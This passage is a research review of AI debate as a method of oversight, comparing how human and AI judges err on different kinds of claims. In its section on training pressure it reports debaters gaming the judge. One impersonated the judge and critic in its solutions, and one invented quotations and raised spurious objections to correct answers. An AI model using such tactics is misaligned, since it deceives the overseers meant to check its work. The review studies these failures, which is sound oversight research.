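|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The table mostly shows that debate helps judges who lack information, as the reading-comprehension studies also found. A debater who has read an article the judge can't see can tell the judge something new whatever kind of claim is in dispute, so the table doesn't establish that debate helps with facts but not with reasoning.

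In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) used the same debate format for seven categories of question on which people disagree, including causes, ethics, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. The questions had no agreed answers, so they measured how often a model stayed neutral. On most categories, judges declared a tie after a debate less often than the same models gave a neutral answer when asked directly. But on questions about how to interpret a short passage, two of the five models became more neutral. The kind of question therefore affected the verdicts, but the study can't show on which kind the judges were wrong more often.

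Another experiment, in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), had almost the right design for this comparison. Its 192 participants each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Lojban's designers stipulated its rules, so a claim that a sentence is grammatical is close to definitional, while many medical questions are empirical. Participants had help from the same AI model on both. But the main tests combine all four topics, so they don't show whether the errors differed between them.

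### Twenty-four failed debates

The most direct evidence about kinds of error comes from an appendix to the 2024 study, for which Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates where their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles that give premises such as "Fae is a cat" and ask whether a conclusion such as "Fae isn't herbivorous" follows. These are conditional claims, and the judge needs no outside knowledge about Fae. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of mostly empirical questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods.

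| Main cause of the wrong verdict | Logic puzzles | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reasoned badly | 11 | 1 |
| The dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question | 0 | 6 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 1 | 2 |
| The judge overlooked part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The judge needed outside evidence | 0 | 1 |

In the logic puzzles, the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this, so the dishonest debater can win even when the transcript contains the refutation.

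The difference between the two columns is unlikely to be chance. Randomly shuffling the 24 failures between the tasks would split the bad reasoning at least as unevenly as 11 to 1 only about once in 9,000 shuffles. But the tasks gave judges different opportunities to go wrong. The puzzles use artificially exact wording, which leaves a dishonest debater little to reinterpret, and few TruthfulQA questions require a long deduction. The counts cover only failures, so they don't show which task judges got wrong more often.

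Most TruthfulQA questions are empirical, but half of the failures were about what the question meant. Sorting the questions by kind of claim beforehand would have prepared the judge for the wrong error. The kind of dispute depends on what the other side contests, as in stasis theory, and a debater who is losing on the facts can contest the wording instead.

In the 2026 training experiment on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob, the critic, learned to complain about ambiguous wording, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority. A judge has good reason to dismiss them in competition problems, which usually have one intended reading, unlike many everyday questions.

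One question in the study by Radharapu and colleagues is whether Joe caused his son's injury. Joe stops to help an injured stranger and is late to collect his son from school, so a neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car. Two debaters could agree on everything that happened and still give opposite answers, because "cause" can mean that the injury wouldn't have happened if Joe had been on time or that he was to blame for it. A judge who picks a winner has also chosen a definition, perhaps without noticing. On questions like this, judges were less neutral after a debate than the models were when they answered directly.

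### Does the judge check the critic's claims?

Judges can make different errors on the same kind of claim. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a strong debater and a weaker judge. The critic could agree with the proposer, and nothing was hidden from the judge.

Three pairs worked on programming problems. The claim "this program is correct" combines many conditional claims, each about what the program will print if given a certain input, and one wrong output refutes it. The other two pairs worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The answer depends on a guess about the rule, which the judge can test against the examples.

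The researchers scored judges on a measure that penalizes accepting every answer. If 70% of answers are correct and a judge accepts them all, the judge is 70% accurate but scores only 41%. The table shows how many points judges gained from debate compared with open consultancy. For correct verdicts, it also shows how often judges worked through the problem themselves instead of relying on what the speakers said.

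| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

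The last two gains could easily be chance. One pair gained from debate on code and two didn't, so the kind of claim can't explain the difference. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks the criticism instead of taking the critic's word for it. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic.

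Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A judge who copied the critic would also score that close, so the evidence that judges did their own checking comes from reviews of the transcripts, which covered only a sample of the code tasks' transcripts.

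In those three pairs, adding a critic lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they accepted right answers about as often as before. Most of the remaining errors on the grid puzzles came from judges adopting the proposer's way of looking at the puzzle, while most of those on code came from judges taking shortcuts. This is some evidence that the task affects the kind of error even when both tasks require reasoning, but different models judged the two tasks.

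Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the successful judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. An error that takes several rounds to develop, such as losing track of a word whose meaning has changed, would therefore hardly show up in these results. A later post by Elasky and colleagues reports that debate also helped the three stronger pairs on mathematics.

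### Judges under training pressure

Nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments to persuade a particular judge, and such training can make a judge's rare errors common.

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 if they are no better than guessing. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

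(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Some invented figures show why the reward alone is misleading. Suppose Alice, the proposer, gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 75% | 0.63 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 94% | 0.29 |

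Alice's mathematics hasn't improved, but her reward has risen because she has learned to get wrong answers accepted.

Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without a critic, she began adding comments to her solutions that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

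With Bob in the debate, Alice didn't develop the same habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. This fits the earlier result that the judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic.

Impersonating the judge doesn't depend on the mathematics of a problem, so it could work on any kind of claim. Kenton and colleagues found another sign that a judge's weaknesses are general. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill learned from the true answers carried over to new problems much less well, while the ability to convince the judge suffered less. They suggest that the judge's errors may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. All of the questions were mathematical, though, so this is only a reason to suspect that the same errors would affect claims about definitions and facts.

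Before the researchers capped the length of Bob's critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. But a short limit may not leave an honest critic enough room to explain a subtle mistake. For example, to show that a word has changed its meaning, a critic has to quote both uses and explain why the difference matters.

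Another team trained debaters on mathematics in 2026 and got a more worrying result. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly accepted these objections. In one version, the critic agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final turn. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led the team to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

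The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Bob also dominated the game until Kenton and colleagues restricted him. In both experiments, the direction of the error depended on who had the advantage. Judges who heard only Alice accepted too many wrong answers, while judges who faced an overpowering critic rejected too many right ones.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then started to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. These are empirical claims about text the judge had in front of it, so even in a mathematics debate a judge can fail by trusting an unsupported factual claim. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and software that checks quotations would presumably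 help too.

Bob learned to classify Alice's answers well when the researchers rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too hard to change. A critic that can classify answers correctly may therefore still be unable to correct the judge's error.

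### Who did it?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), a team at Brown University, used detective stories to study how people judge empirical claims. AI debaters accused two different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each of the 369 judges read one debate, without having read the story, and chose a culprit. The debaters had instructions not to invent facts, so the judges mainly had to weigh evidence rather than detect lies.

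In most of the debates, one side's speeches targeted one of four known weaknesses in human judgment: giving too much weight to early information, preferring longer answers, being impressed by jargon and overlooking fallacies. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half.

Manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is measured from the midpoint, so a side won about 17 points more often when its own speeches were manipulated than when its opponent's were. The estimates for the four weaknesses ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant by itself, and there was no sign that they differed from each other.

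The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary manipulation, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way. But they only instructed the debaters to argue in these ways, and debaters trained against human judges might find something more effective.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each of the four stories used only one order, so the difference could also come from the stories themselves. The honest side may have had an easier case in the two stories where it spoke first. If there were about as many judgments for each order, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing.

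Among judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, who cited such things as motive or opportunity. This comes close to a comparison between kinds of claim, because people can observe a footprint under a window, whereas a motive supports a conditional claim about what someone would do if they had that reason. But the judges chose what to focus on, and careful readers may have been more likely to notice the physical evidence, so the figures don't show that directing a judge towards it would help.

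### Judges who have already made up their minds

A judge who knows which answer the AI system prefers, as people reviewing an AI agent's work often would, could be biased before the debate starts. The judge could be affected by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and by automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right.

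In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right. By design, its direct answers were correct for three of each person's four questions. Participants gave their own answer, questioned the model and then answered again. Before questioning it, half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers, much like the opening round of a debate.

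Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's direct answer every time would have given them 75%. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%. This difference in improvement wasn't significant, although those who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. On average, someone who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer would have moved to about 74% after reading both arguments, and to 83% without them. So the arguments seem to have made people defer to the model less without making them much better at knowing when to defer.

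Some participants detected the model's errors. In 72 cases, a person answered correctly although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, combined useful information from several questions, or both.

Recchia and colleagues also argue that the results of an earlier, more optimistic study of people working with AI partly reflected a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting what the AI says. Suppose a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions, and the AI gets 75% of all the questions right. Together they will be right 80% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75), even if the person can't evaluate a single argument. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same strategy gives 99.2%, so the benefit nearly disappears as the AI improves.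 A team that outperforms both of its members may therefore still have a judge who can't detect errors.

In a second experiment, people checked the AI's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This matters especially for empirical claims, because looking for evidence is the obvious way to check a doubtful fact. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to simple methods in particular settings and provide little evidence about the prospects for AI oversight in general.

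Radharapu and colleagues conclude that AI judges, too, mostly keep their initial stance whoever is arguing. When they swapped in stronger and weaker debaters, a judge's level of neutrality barely changed. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps to prevent urinary infections, judges tended to answer "no". In effect, without being instructed to, they placed the burden of proof on whoever said "yes".

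### Errors these experiments didn't count

Each kind of claim has a characteristic error. A judge can miss a change in what a word means in a definitional claim, refuse to reason from the supposition in a conditional claim, or trust an empirical claim that nobody has supported. There are signs of all three errors in the experiments, but none of the experiments measured how often they happen.

| Error | Closest evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
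|---|---|---|
| Missing a change of meaning | Six TruthfulQA failures in which the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question | Debates in which a word changes its meaning partway through |
| Rejecting a supposition | Eleven logic puzzles that the judge got wrong by reasoning badly | Premises that the judge believes are false |
| Trusting an unsupported fact | A weakened judge who believed invented quotations | How often this happened, and whether judges do the same with claims about the outside world |

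The six TruthfulQA failures don't establish an error rate, because nobody reported how often debaters tried this tactic. It would have worked three times out of four if they tried it in eight debates, but only one time in ten if they tried it in sixty. These debaters also chose a convenient reading of the question, which is different from equivocation, where a debater uses a word in one sense and then another. In the Brown study, equivocation wasn't among the fallacies in the speeches.

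Experiments have measured error rates on definitions given in a contract or a glossary, and models made the most mistakes when a familiar word had an unfamiliar meaning. That may be a form of confirmation bias, since a judge comes to the debate already knowing the usual meaning of a word like "safe". But nobody was arguing with the models in those experiments, so the error rates may not carry over to debates.

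When judges evaluate suppositions, different errors can lead to the same wrong verdict. A judge who rejects a valid conclusion may have made a logical error or refused to accept a premise. The logic puzzles can't easily separate these, because a judge has no reason to doubt that Fae is a cat. If the premise were that Fae is a cat and that all cats are herbivorous, a judge who answered that Fae eats meat would clearly have relied on what real cats eat instead of the premise.

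Trust in unsupported facts is hard to measure for a different reason: it is sometimes correct. For example, a judge may reasonably believe an unsupported figure that a well-informed opponent hasn't disputed. This is a mistake only if the judge would have believed a false figure just as readily. To measure this error, an experimenter would have to compare how the judge treats true and false claims that come with equally little support. The detective-story debates couldn't show the error because the debaters had to keep to the facts. The debates about little-known technologies did include false claims that the judge couldn't check, but the results count wrong verdicts, not the particular claims that judges believed.
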